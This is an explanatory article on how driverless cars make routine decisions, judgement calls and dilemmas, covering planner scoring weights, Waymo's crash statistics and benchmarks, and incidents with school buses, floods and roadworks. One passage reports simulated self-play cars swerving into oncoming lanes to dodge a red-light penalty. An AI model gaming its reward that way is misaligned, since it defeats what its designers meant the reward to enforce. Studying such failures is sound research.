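# How AI systems handle routine decisions and moral judgement in safety-critical work

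## Routine decisions, judgement calls and moral dilemmas

AI systems now make many safety decisions that people used to make. Software brakes cars, flags suspicious patches on medical scans and, in a growing number of cities, drives taxis without a driver. Much of this work is repetitive and has a right answer that anyone can check afterwards. People disagree about whether software should handle the rest. Driving offers the most evidence, because a driverless car can face both kinds of decision on the same street within a minute.

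Such a car might be driving past a primary school at the end of the school day. A man steps off the kerb thirty metres ahead, and the car has to brake. Further on, double-parked delivery vans hide the pavement, and the car has to choose how fast to pass them. Then a cyclist falls directly in front of it, too close for it to stop. The car will hit the cyclist unless it swerves towards two people at a crossing.

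Braking for the man is a *routine decision*, a choice that recurs often, has a stated goal and a checkable right answer, and gives quick feedback. Choosing a speed past the vans is a *judgement call*, a choice in which someone must first work out what matters, because no rule settles the case or several rules conflict. The speed limit there sets only a maximum. (In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.) The fallen cyclist presents a *collision dilemma*, in which every available manoeuvre puts someone at risk, so the choice determines who bears the risk.

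### What makes a decision routine

Engineers can automate braking for pedestrians with some confidence because they can tell whether they have succeeded. The goal is clear, and nobody disputes the right answer. The situation comes up often enough for engineers to measure a failure rate, and they can see within seconds whether the braking worked.

Without an agreed answer, an accuracy figure measures only agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. Without repetition, engineers can't measure how often the system is right, and handling a strange junction correctly twice is very little evidence of reliability. Without a clear goal, engineers have to score the system on a stand-in, such as keeping to the speed limit, and the system may score well on it while failing at what the stand-in was meant to measure.

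Slow feedback is a familiar problem in medicine, where a biopsy may confirm a flagged scan weeks later and the scans that the software passed over may never be reviewed again. On the school street, the feedback is misleading. A car that passes the vans at 25 mph will nearly always get by without incident, as will one that passes them at 12 mph, and their records will differ only in that the faster car arrived sooner. A system that learned from outcomes alone would learn to speed up, and would keep doing so until a child ran into the road.

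### Unusual cases, discretion and conflicts of value

People often use "judgement" for three difficulties that call for different remedies.

Some situations are unusual but not morally difficult. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead, with the lanes around it physically clear. Hardly anyone would argue for driving past. The difficulty is in recognising a burning car and understanding the danger it poses, which more data or broader general knowledge can fix.

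In other situations, applying a rule takes discretion. When a van blocks the lane and a solid line forbids crossing into the next one, human drivers look carefully and cross. To decide when that is acceptable, someone has to consider what the line is for. *PlanWAM* (2026), a paper on a learned driving system, reports that the second version of NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark that scores planned paths against recorded traffic, waives a rule wherever the human driver in the recording scored zero on it. This avoids the question by relying on the recorded driver's judgement, which works as long as the driver had a good reason to break the rule.

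A conflict of values remains even when everyone knows the facts and has read the rule sensibly. Data can narrow the estimate of the risk to children who may not be there, but it cannot determine how much delay, for the passenger and the traffic behind, is worth a given reduction in that risk. Collision dilemmas are the starkest conflicts of this kind and apparently among the rarest. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025), a paper by legal and engineering scholars in Hungary, lists the standard complaints about them: real traffic offers more than two options, nobody can calculate in advance who will be hurt, and developers work mainly on avoiding the situation. Choosing a speed past the vans involves a milder conflict that arises every school day.

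A self-driving car that fails to recognise a fire has a perception problem, whatever values its designers hold. Even with perfect perception, the car might drive past a school faster than parents there would accept, because perception alone doesn't determine what speed is acceptable.

### How a driving system picks a path

An *automated driving system* is hardware and software that does all the driving within set limits. These limits, called its *operational design domain*, are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, includes time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. Under safety guidance from the University of York, the vehicle must also detect when its conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state.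 An operational design domain does not specify how hard the decisions within it will be. For example, the school street at three o'clock on a dry afternoon falls well within most domains, unless the operator has excluded it.

Inside the domain, the system repeats one cycle many times a second. It starts with perception, in which software turns readings from cameras, laser scanners and radar into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Waymo splits this work between a fast component, which fuses the sensor data, and a slower vision-language model, which relates camera images to general knowledge and handles cases like the burning car. Waymo (2026) still describes the design as "thinking fast and slow". The fast component handles the man on the kerb. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" in a similar case, when an object appears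 from behind a parked car (*Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*).

Next the system predicts where everything will move, drafts candidate paths and chooses among them. The *planner* picks the vehicle's path and speed. Waymo's account mentions a separate layer that checks the chosen path but gives no scoring formula. Academic papers do publish the formulas for their planners, and *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that readers can follow from start to finish.

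Mosaic combines two planners. One follows hand-written rules. It drafts 15 paths by combining five target speeds (20% to 100% of the speed limit) with three positions across the lane, then proposes the best. The other has learned from recorded driving and proposes a single path. A shared check rejects any proposal that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps moving at their present speed. If both proposals pass, Mosaic chooses the one with the higher score. If neither does, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared, which happened in 0.12% of time steps. Without the check, at-fault collisions across 1,118 simulated scenarios rose from 16 to 40.

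If the vans hide a child from every sensor, the car has no position or speed for the child, so its forecast of traffic on that street leaves the child out. Unless engineers add a term for what the sensors cannot detect, the fast path and the slow one look equally safe.

When an automated driving system cannot or should not continue, it tries to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop, typically at the side of the road. Deciding whether it should stop can require judgement, because a stopped car can block a fire engine.

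Before it comes to that, the system may request *remote assistance*, in which remote staff answer its questions or suggest a path but do not steer. The California DMV distinguishes these assistants from remote drivers, who brake, steer or accelerate in real time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The assistants respond to requests from the software and do not watch the cars continuously. The software can reject their advice.

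Outsiders doubt that the line is so clear. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman points out that a car can be "in charge" of the driving task while a person does part of it. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven American firms, Senator Edward J. Markey's office found that Tesla lets remote staff drive at up to 10 mph and that none of the seven would disclose how often staff step in. The report also cites a federal finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

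Remote staff can do little to help with any of the three decisions on the school street. Braking and the decision about the fallen cyclist happen too fast for a conversation. There is time to consult staff about the speed past the vans, but the software wouldn't send a request because it detects no problem.

### Where values enter as numbers

Mosaic scores each surviving path with a single formula:

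$$S = S_{\text{coll}} \cdot S_{\text{driv}} \cdot S_{\text{dir}} \cdot G_{\text{prog}} \cdot \frac{7\,T + 5\,P + 2\,C}{14}$$

Every term runs from 0 to 1. The first three cover avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable surface and driving in the right direction. They multiply everything else, so a zero in any of them gives the path a score of zero. $G_{\text{prog}}$ penalises standing still. The fraction is a weighted average of time-to-collision ($T$, which is higher when any predicted collision is further off), progress ($P$) and comfort ($C$).

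The weights 7, 5 and 2 are value choices, because changing them can change which path the car takes. Suppose, as an invented example, that one of the vans starts to edge out. The faster path makes full progress but has a predicted collision 2.4 seconds away, which gives $T = 0.8$ on Mosaic's three-second scale. The slower path has $T = 1$ and $P = 0.8$. Both get full marks for comfort. The faster path scores 0.90 and the slower one 0.93, so the car slows down. With the weights of 5, 5 and 2 that *PlanWAM* gives for the first version of NAVSIM, the two paths tie at 0.92. With 5 for time-to-collision and 7 for progress, the car takes the faster path.

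Changing the weights may make little difference in most scenes. When Le Large and colleagues halved and doubled the weights on time-to-collision and progress, the overall benchmark result moved by at most 0.33 points out of 100. This is presumably because the safe path and the quick path are nearly the same in most traffic. The judgement calls are the few scenes where the two paths differ, and an average over a thousand scenes can hide them.

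Obeying the law can also be one weighted factor among several. *CaRL* (2025), a paper on training planners by reward, reports that nuPlan, the benchmark used to test Mosaic, weights route completion, time-to-collision, compliance with the speed limit and comfort in a ratio of 5:5:4:2. Speeding lowers the score, but a quicker trip can recover some of the lost points.

Some values get into a planner without anyone choosing them. Mosaic's collision term measures how much of the car's own area overlaps with the thing it hits. A person covers perhaps half a square metre of road and a car about ten, so on the printed formula a path that runs someone over loses around 5% on that term, far less than a path that rams another car. The two-second check would normally reject such a path first, and Mosaic is research code that no taxi runs. Still, the small penalty looks like a by-product of the geometry.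 The planner in the older *LookOut* (2021) handled this more deliberately, scoring collisions separately for each class of road user and penalising high speed close to others.

Planners that learn by trial and error get their values from rewards. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by letting them drive among copies of themselves. A car received 0.25 for each waypoint it reached, up to eight. At the strictest setting, hitting another vehicle at 10 metres per second brought a penalty of 2, equal to the reward for all eight waypoints. A crash at that setting also ended the run, so the car could collect no further rewards.

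The cars learned the behaviour that the rewards encouraged. The researchers set no penalty at stop lines because they wanted cars to give way there, not necessarily to halt. They then reviewed 117 violations in a separate simulator that requires a full stop. In 62% of them, there was no other vehicle the car needed to deal with, so the failure to stop could leniently be called sensible discretion. In 14%, the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. At red lights, where a penalty did apply, some cars swung into the oncoming lane to avoid the painted line that triggered it.

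A planner cannot run until its weights have values, so its code already contains some answer to the trade-off between delay and danger, whether or not anyone debated it. *According to Whose Morals?* argues that nobody can translate moral preferences into a formal specification. That may be right for a complete morality, but the planner's weights do specify this one trade-off.

### What a language model does with a described case

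A *language model* is an AI system trained to predict text, and anyone can ask one for a verdict and reasons on a described case. Given a paragraph about the school street, the model splits the text into short pieces called tokens and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It selects one, appends it and repeats the calculation, producing both the verdict and the reasons this way. Developers also train the model on sample answers and on ratings of its output, which makes it more likely to give the kinds of answer that raters preferred. A separate dispute is whether a good verdict reflects moral competence (getting it right because of the considerations that make it right) or only moral performance.

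Judging a written scenario correctly leaves much of the driving problem unsolved. Whoever wrote "vans stand double-parked beside a school at the end of the day" had already noticed the school, the time and the blocked view. A car has to pick those facts out of camera images that also contain many irrelevant ones, then steer and brake accordingly before the scene changes.

Some experimental driving models write out their reasoning and produce a path. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reasoning leads to the path. They built about 50,000 training examples from real driving records, each with written reasoning that matched the human driver's path, and trained versions of the same models with different parts of this data removed. Removing the reasoning barely changed the planning scores, but removing the car's own recent motion and its navigation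 instructions cut them sharply. One version with no camera images or reasoning matched or beat the full version, apparently because a car's motion over the next three seconds is usually similar to its motion over the previous three.

An explanation also can't affect the path if the system writes it after choosing the path. The system in *GridDriver* (Winter, Engel and colleagues, 2026) can write its explanation before or after the path. On the road, in a research vehicle, the team had it write the explanation afterwards. An explanation written first is available to the model when it plans, but the models that Song and colleagues trained to reason first made little use of their reasoning.

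## Crash records of driverless cars in everyday traffic

A driverless car makes thousands of decisions on a trip, and crash records show how often those decisions end in a collision. Waymo has the longest public record in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that, compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same places, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 82% fewer in each of two broader categories, crashes that caused any injury and crashes that set off an airbag. These were still its latest figures in late November.

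Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, regardless of who was at fault, and the company estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020. The gap depends heavily on the kind of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
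| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following on from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Junctions account for almost half of the total difference. Avoiding a crash there mostly means noticing who is coming, predicting whether they will stop and giving way in time. These are routine decisions, because the same situations recur every day and the right response is rarely in doubt. Software should do well at them because it does not get tired or distracted by a phone.

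Waymo's researchers published a similar breakdown in a peer-reviewed journal after 56.7 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) sorted crashes into eleven types. Waymo reports the results as 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions, 92% fewer with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* puts the reduction for suspected serious injuries at 85%. Apart from the 85% figure, which rests on very few crashes, the results have barely changed while the mileage has almost quintupled.

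### How the human benchmark works

Under a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, driverless-car companies have had to report even trivial contact, whereas human drivers often don't report crashes that cause real damage. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) counts 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal reports, but in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore bases its main comparison on injuries and airbag deployments, which the records for both groups capture fairly well.

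To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo uses police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Most crashes in a company's record involve only one of its own cars, so the per-driver figure is the fair comparison. American police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

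Waymo then adjusts for place, because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others:

$$R = \sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the human crash rate in one small area, $w_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles in that area, and $R$ is the benchmark. As an invented example, suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their citywide rate is 3. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 5. A fleet with a rate of 4 would then look worse than human drivers when compared with the citywide rate, but better when compared with the benchmark.

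The measured safety advantage of driverless cars can depend more on the local human crash rate than on the cars' own performance. Waymo's injury-crash rates are fairly similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. But the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49, so Waymo's rate is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 65% lower in Los Angeles.

Waymo also corrects its benchmark for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which a federal study put at 32% of the total. Dividing the police count by 0.68 raises the benchmark by nearly half. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%, and the number avoided would fall from 841 to about 510. In September 2026 Waymo claimed that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, assuming that each crash would have hurt at least one person. "At least" is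 too strong for an estimate that depends so much on one correction. The overall finding doesn't depend on it, because the airbag comparison uses no such correction and also shows an 82% reduction.

Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers cannot account for some differences, such as the time of day when each is on the road. Crash rates rise late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages that don't show when people drove.

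### What three serious crashes can show

The most striking percentage is based on the fewest crashes. In the data to March 2026, Waymo reported 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than expected for human drivers, a difference of 47. This implies that human drivers would have had about 50 such crashes and Waymo's cars had 3.

Chance strongly affects a count as small as three crashes. Statisticians usually model such counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. The 95% interval for the true average over those miles runs from 0.6 crashes, at which three or more would still occur 2.5% of the time, to 8.8, at which three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Dividing these limits by the expected 50 gives 1.2% and 17.5%, so the data are consistent with any reduction from about 82% to about 99%. The expected count is also uncertain,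 and if it should have been 40, the lower end would drop to 78%.

Chance alone could not plausibly explain 3 serious crashes when 50 were expected. By June the expected number had risen to 58 and the count was still 3, which narrows the range for the estimated reduction to roughly 85% to 99%. The count could still rise, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and lists the case as "unknown" until it gets one. Each extra crash would lower the estimate by less than two percentage points.

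The interval accounts only for chance. It treats crashes as independent, although thousands of cars running the same program can all make the same mistake. Waymo pools every software release because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyse. The result therefore describes a mixture of past versions, and the next version could be better or worse.

### Checks from outside the company

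Waymo analyses its own safety, chooses which outcomes to feature and supplies the mileage. In June 2025 it refocused its public page on the most severe outcomes and left minor collisions to the downloadable files, which makes its record look better. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. However, Waymo has to file its crash reports with NHTSA, and anyone can download the data and redo the calculation.

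The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied federal records of all companies' driverless car crashes from 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 records and had 736 incidents left after removing duplicates, incidents on private property, incidents during manual driving and events that were not really crashes. They then read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous name. They concluded that such a person would have called, or might have, in 22% of the incidents.

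On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. That probably explains why rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

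IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes. The coding is subjective, the researchers knew which crashes involved driverless cars, and they had to use Waymo's own mileage, but the result almost exactly matches what Waymo found by another method. Results varied by city. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than people's. The San Francisco reduction was likely smaller partly because Teoh and colleagues used the crash rate for the whole urban area and did not weight it towards the dense streets where Waymo drove most.

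Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. A liability claim also comes closer to measuring fault, because the injured party makes it against whoever seems responsible. Di Lillo and colleagues compared claims from 3.8 million driverless miles with human drivers' claims, in a peer-reviewed study that the reinsurer Swiss Re led with Waymo (*Comparative safety performance of autonomous- and human drivers*, 2024). The driverless cars had a 76% lower rate of property-damage claims. They had no bodily-injury claims, but this is weak evidence over so short a distance.

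A follow-up, which Waymo lists as still under peer review, covers 25 million miles and finds 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. This addresses an objection, reported by Infobae, that comparing a new, sensor-laden car with the average car on the road mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Newer safety equipment seems to explain only a little of the gap.

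### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Fatal crashes are too rare for any of these methods. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, worked out the distances in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If a fleet causes deaths at a rate $r$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-rn}$. To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, it has to drive without a death until that chance falls to 5%:

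$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

Kalra and Paddock used the US rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and calculated 275 million miles. A rate of about 1.2, roughly the national rate in 2024, gives 250 million miles, and a rate of 1.0 gives 300 million.

Waymo has now driven about that far, but the calculation assumes that nobody dies. At the 2024 rate, one death raises the required distance to about 395 million miles, and a second raises it to about 525 million. Waymo includes any fatal crashes in its count of three serious ones instead of publishing them separately, and says it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes rural roads and freeways.

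Even passing this test would show only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would require recording about 96 deaths, which would take about 8 billion miles at the human rate. Waymo said in June 2026 that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, recording 96 deaths would take nearly 40 years, or longer if its cars are safer than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal data for 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. At the national rate, human drivers would also have a better than even chance of driving that far without a death.

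Waymo instead uses less severe crashes and simulation. In its reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about how people die on the road, but reconstructing human drivers' crashes cannot reveal deaths that only software would cause.

### Roads, drivers and empty cars

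Analysts also worry that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The place adjustment addresses much of this concern by comparing the cars with people driving in the same neighbourhoods. It cannot show how the cars would perform on a snowy rural road, and it provides little evidence about freeways, which the benchmark excludes.

The average human driver may also be too low a standard, since the average includes drunk, exhausted and distracted people. Waymo replies that its cars share the road with these drivers, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to admit the cars, but a parent choosing between a Waymo and a careful friend needs a comparison with careful drivers, which doesn't exist. To match Waymo, that friend would need to have fewer than a fifth of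 the average driver's injury crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used professional drivers as the benchmark, drawing on human ride-hail trips in San Francisco, but Waymo had reported only about a million driverless pilot miles there at the time.

Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that the company's cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their recent miles in California. This lowers the injury rate because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. It cannot explain most of the gap, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and injuries to pedestrians fell by more than injuries overall.

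Empty miles matter more to the injury risk of a trip. If every passenger mile requires an empty one, Waymo's injury rate per passenger mile doubles to about 1.3 per million, still about 64% below the human rate per mile. Waymo says that its service would have to increase total mileage by over 80% to cause more crashes overall, but this understates the increase needed. At an 82% lower crash rate, its cars would have to drive more than five times as far as the human drivers they replaced.

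### What other operators publish

Almost none of this analysis can be done for companies other than Waymo, because American companies must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS says that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. The institute counted 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 for Amazon's Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company. About 35% of Cruise's reported incidents were that serious, compared with 18% to 19% for the others. Cruise may have had worse crashes or reported fewer minor ones.

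The same gap rules out a comparison with Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla has for years published miles per crash for its driver-assistance software, which a person in the driving seat has to supervise. When the driver takes over in time to prevent a crash, there is none to count, so the figures measure the software and the driver together. Miles per crash is also easy to misread. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while going from 750,000 to a million cuts it by only a quarter, though both are gains of 250,000 miles.

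Researchers can compare the types of crashes that companies have even without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does this for every company that files federal reports. If junction crashes make up a smaller share of a fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, the fleet is relatively good at junctions, but it could still crash more often than human drivers overall.

Singapore's regulator has begun publishing quarterly reports with data that American regulators do not require. The first gives the distance each operator covered and a human benchmark of 0.37 accidents per million kilometres (The Business Times, *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026*, 2026). The passenger vehicles drove 189,300 kilometres without an injury. Human drivers would be expected to have 0.07 accidents over that distance, so they would very probably have had none either.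 This reporting is better than America's, but the distance is still far too small to judge how safe the vehicles are.

### Judgement calls inside the average

Waymo argues that its crash rate could not be so low if its cars failed at the hard situations people meet over a lifetime of driving, such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car or another driver running a red light. The record supports this claim for situations like these, which call for a fast reaction with an obvious right answer. It is much weaker evidence about judgement calls, because a crash rate measures only collisions per mile, and Waymo's published data do not show how many judgement calls came up in those miles or how well the cars made them.

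The average could easily hide poor judgement, as some invented numbers show. If a judgement call arose once every 10,000 miles, Waymo's record would include about 27,000 of them. If the car chose badly in one case out of ten, and one bad choice in a thousand injured someone, bad judgement would account for about three of the 180 injury crashes. If the car chose badly half the time, there would be about eleven more injury crashes, and Waymo's overall reduction would fall from 82% to 81%.

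Choosing a speed past the vans outside the school is a decision of this kind. The Santa Monica collision, in which a child suffered minor injuries, is presumably one of the seven pedestrian crashes in Waymo's table. It would count as one crash whether or not the car's speed was sensible. The table also doesn't separate children from adults, or school streets from other streets.

Crash records omit the many bad decisions that don't cause a crash. Illegally passing a stopped school bus raises the injury rate only if the car hits someone. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports a recall over eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes, none of which led to a collision, according to Waymo. Koopman, whom Infobae cites, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can be publicity that plays down such cases. He has a point about the dashboards, but injuries have still fallen.

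Investigators can learn more by examining what a car did when nobody was hurt. The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S’pore roads* (2026) describes several such reviews. In one, a car from the ride-hailing company Grab braked as it approached a green light, forcing two vehicles behind it to brake. The authorities ruled this a traffic violation. In another, still under review, a Grab car on a test drive began a left turn on green while two pedestrians stood at the crossing. It had been tracking both, and when one began to cross, the car and its safety operator braked and steered away. Grab stopped testing at all similar junctions.

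## Incidents in which driverless cars had to judge an unusual situation

Crash totals leave out most bad decisions, so the best evidence about judgement comes from individual incidents that somebody filmed, ticketed or investigated. Since 2025, American regulators have published documents on several such incidents, nearly all involving Waymo. If an account is detailed enough, a reader can tell whether the software missed something, recognised it but applied the wrong rule, or had no rule to follow and chose badly.

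### Stopped school buses

Blad (2026) explains in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that every American state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus loading or unloading children on a two-lane road without a median. The bus signals them to stop with flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out on an arm.

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street and halted. A careful driver would have waited there until the bus's lights went off. The car instead steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away down the other side past the stop sign, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

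In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars. It explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the cars were stopping for a bus, or had already stopped, when a second instruction took over, which was not to hold up "priority vehicles", including buses. In August 2025 Waymo had released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and from then on the system sometimes concluded that the car was in the bus's way and should move.

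Waymo's system wrongly predicted that a school bus with its stop arm out was about to move. It then put getting out of the way ahead of the legal duty to stay stopped. This was a failure to follow a rule, and Waymo fixed it by reversing these priorities. The company installed the fix on every car between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The fault cannot explain every case. Atlanta's schools counted six violations from May onwards, and video of them shows Waymo cars crossing a double yellow line at least three times, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the first violation was in May, it happened three months before the release that Waymo blames.

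Violations continued after the repair. On 19 December a Waymo car in Austin drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus, Blad reports. The cars may also have had trouble recognising the buses' lights, because Waymo met the Austin school district that month to review data on their patterns, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a January incident in which a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus on a remote assistant's wrong advice. It was published by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no enforcement powers. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. The company refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens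 investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 cars, and Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA's and Waymo's statements can both be true if the later incidents happened mainly in the winter, but neither gives a rate. There may be more incidents after the repair partly because that period is much longer than the one before it, Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled, and school districts had started looking for violations. The lack of citations may be partly because police can cite only violations that someone records and reports, and schools were closed for much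 of the summer.

Human drivers pass stopped buses an estimated 42 million times a year across the country, according to a survey that Blad cites. Waymo says it is confident that its cars do better, and points out that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year. Waymo's cars committed about two dozen there in the first five months of the school year, or perhaps 45 over a full one, which is a little under half a percent of the human total. Waymo's cars therefore did better than people only if they made up more than about half a percent of the vehicles that met a stopped bus in Austin, and Waymo did not give that share in its statement.

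### Flooded roads

Flooded roads are hard to judge because nothing marks how deep is too deep. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The system detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and carried on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The failure was in deciding how to respond to water of unknown depth, not in detecting it.

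A careful driver who couldn't tell how deep the water was would stop and find another way. Suppose a detour adds ten minutes, and driving into deep water is as bad as losing 10,000 minutes. The detour is the better choice whenever the chance of deep water is above one in a thousand. Slowing down suits most hazards because it gives a car more time to react, but a car can lose control in deep water even at low speed. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, because the driver behind may not expect it. That may be why the problem arose on higher-speed roads.

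As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when they might flood, while it worked on a final fix. This narrowed the cars' operational design domain but did not change how they make decisions. The limits seem to have missed some places. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

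### Closed freeway lanes

Roadworks combine both kinds of problem. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says this happened because the cars failed to recognise the signs.

On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first would be a fault in the car's priorities and the second a fault in its perception. A careful driver would brake and stay out of the closed lane, because people may be working there. Elliot Slade, a passenger whose car entered a construction zone that month, told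 CBS News that it sped up despite the signs, the lights and the police in the distance.

The incidents in these 13 entries happened on just three days, probably because cars with the same software tend to fail together when they reach the same roadworks.

Waymo suspended freeway driving and updated its software. The new version recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that enter a zone. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

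On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco during a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The company says the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

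The traffic break was unusual but not morally difficult. Drivers are normally allowed to overtake a slow car, but here the slow cars were police cars, and the way they were being driven meant that everyone should stay behind. A person who had never seen a traffic break would probably work this out from the flashing lights and the other drivers hanging back.

### Emergency scenes

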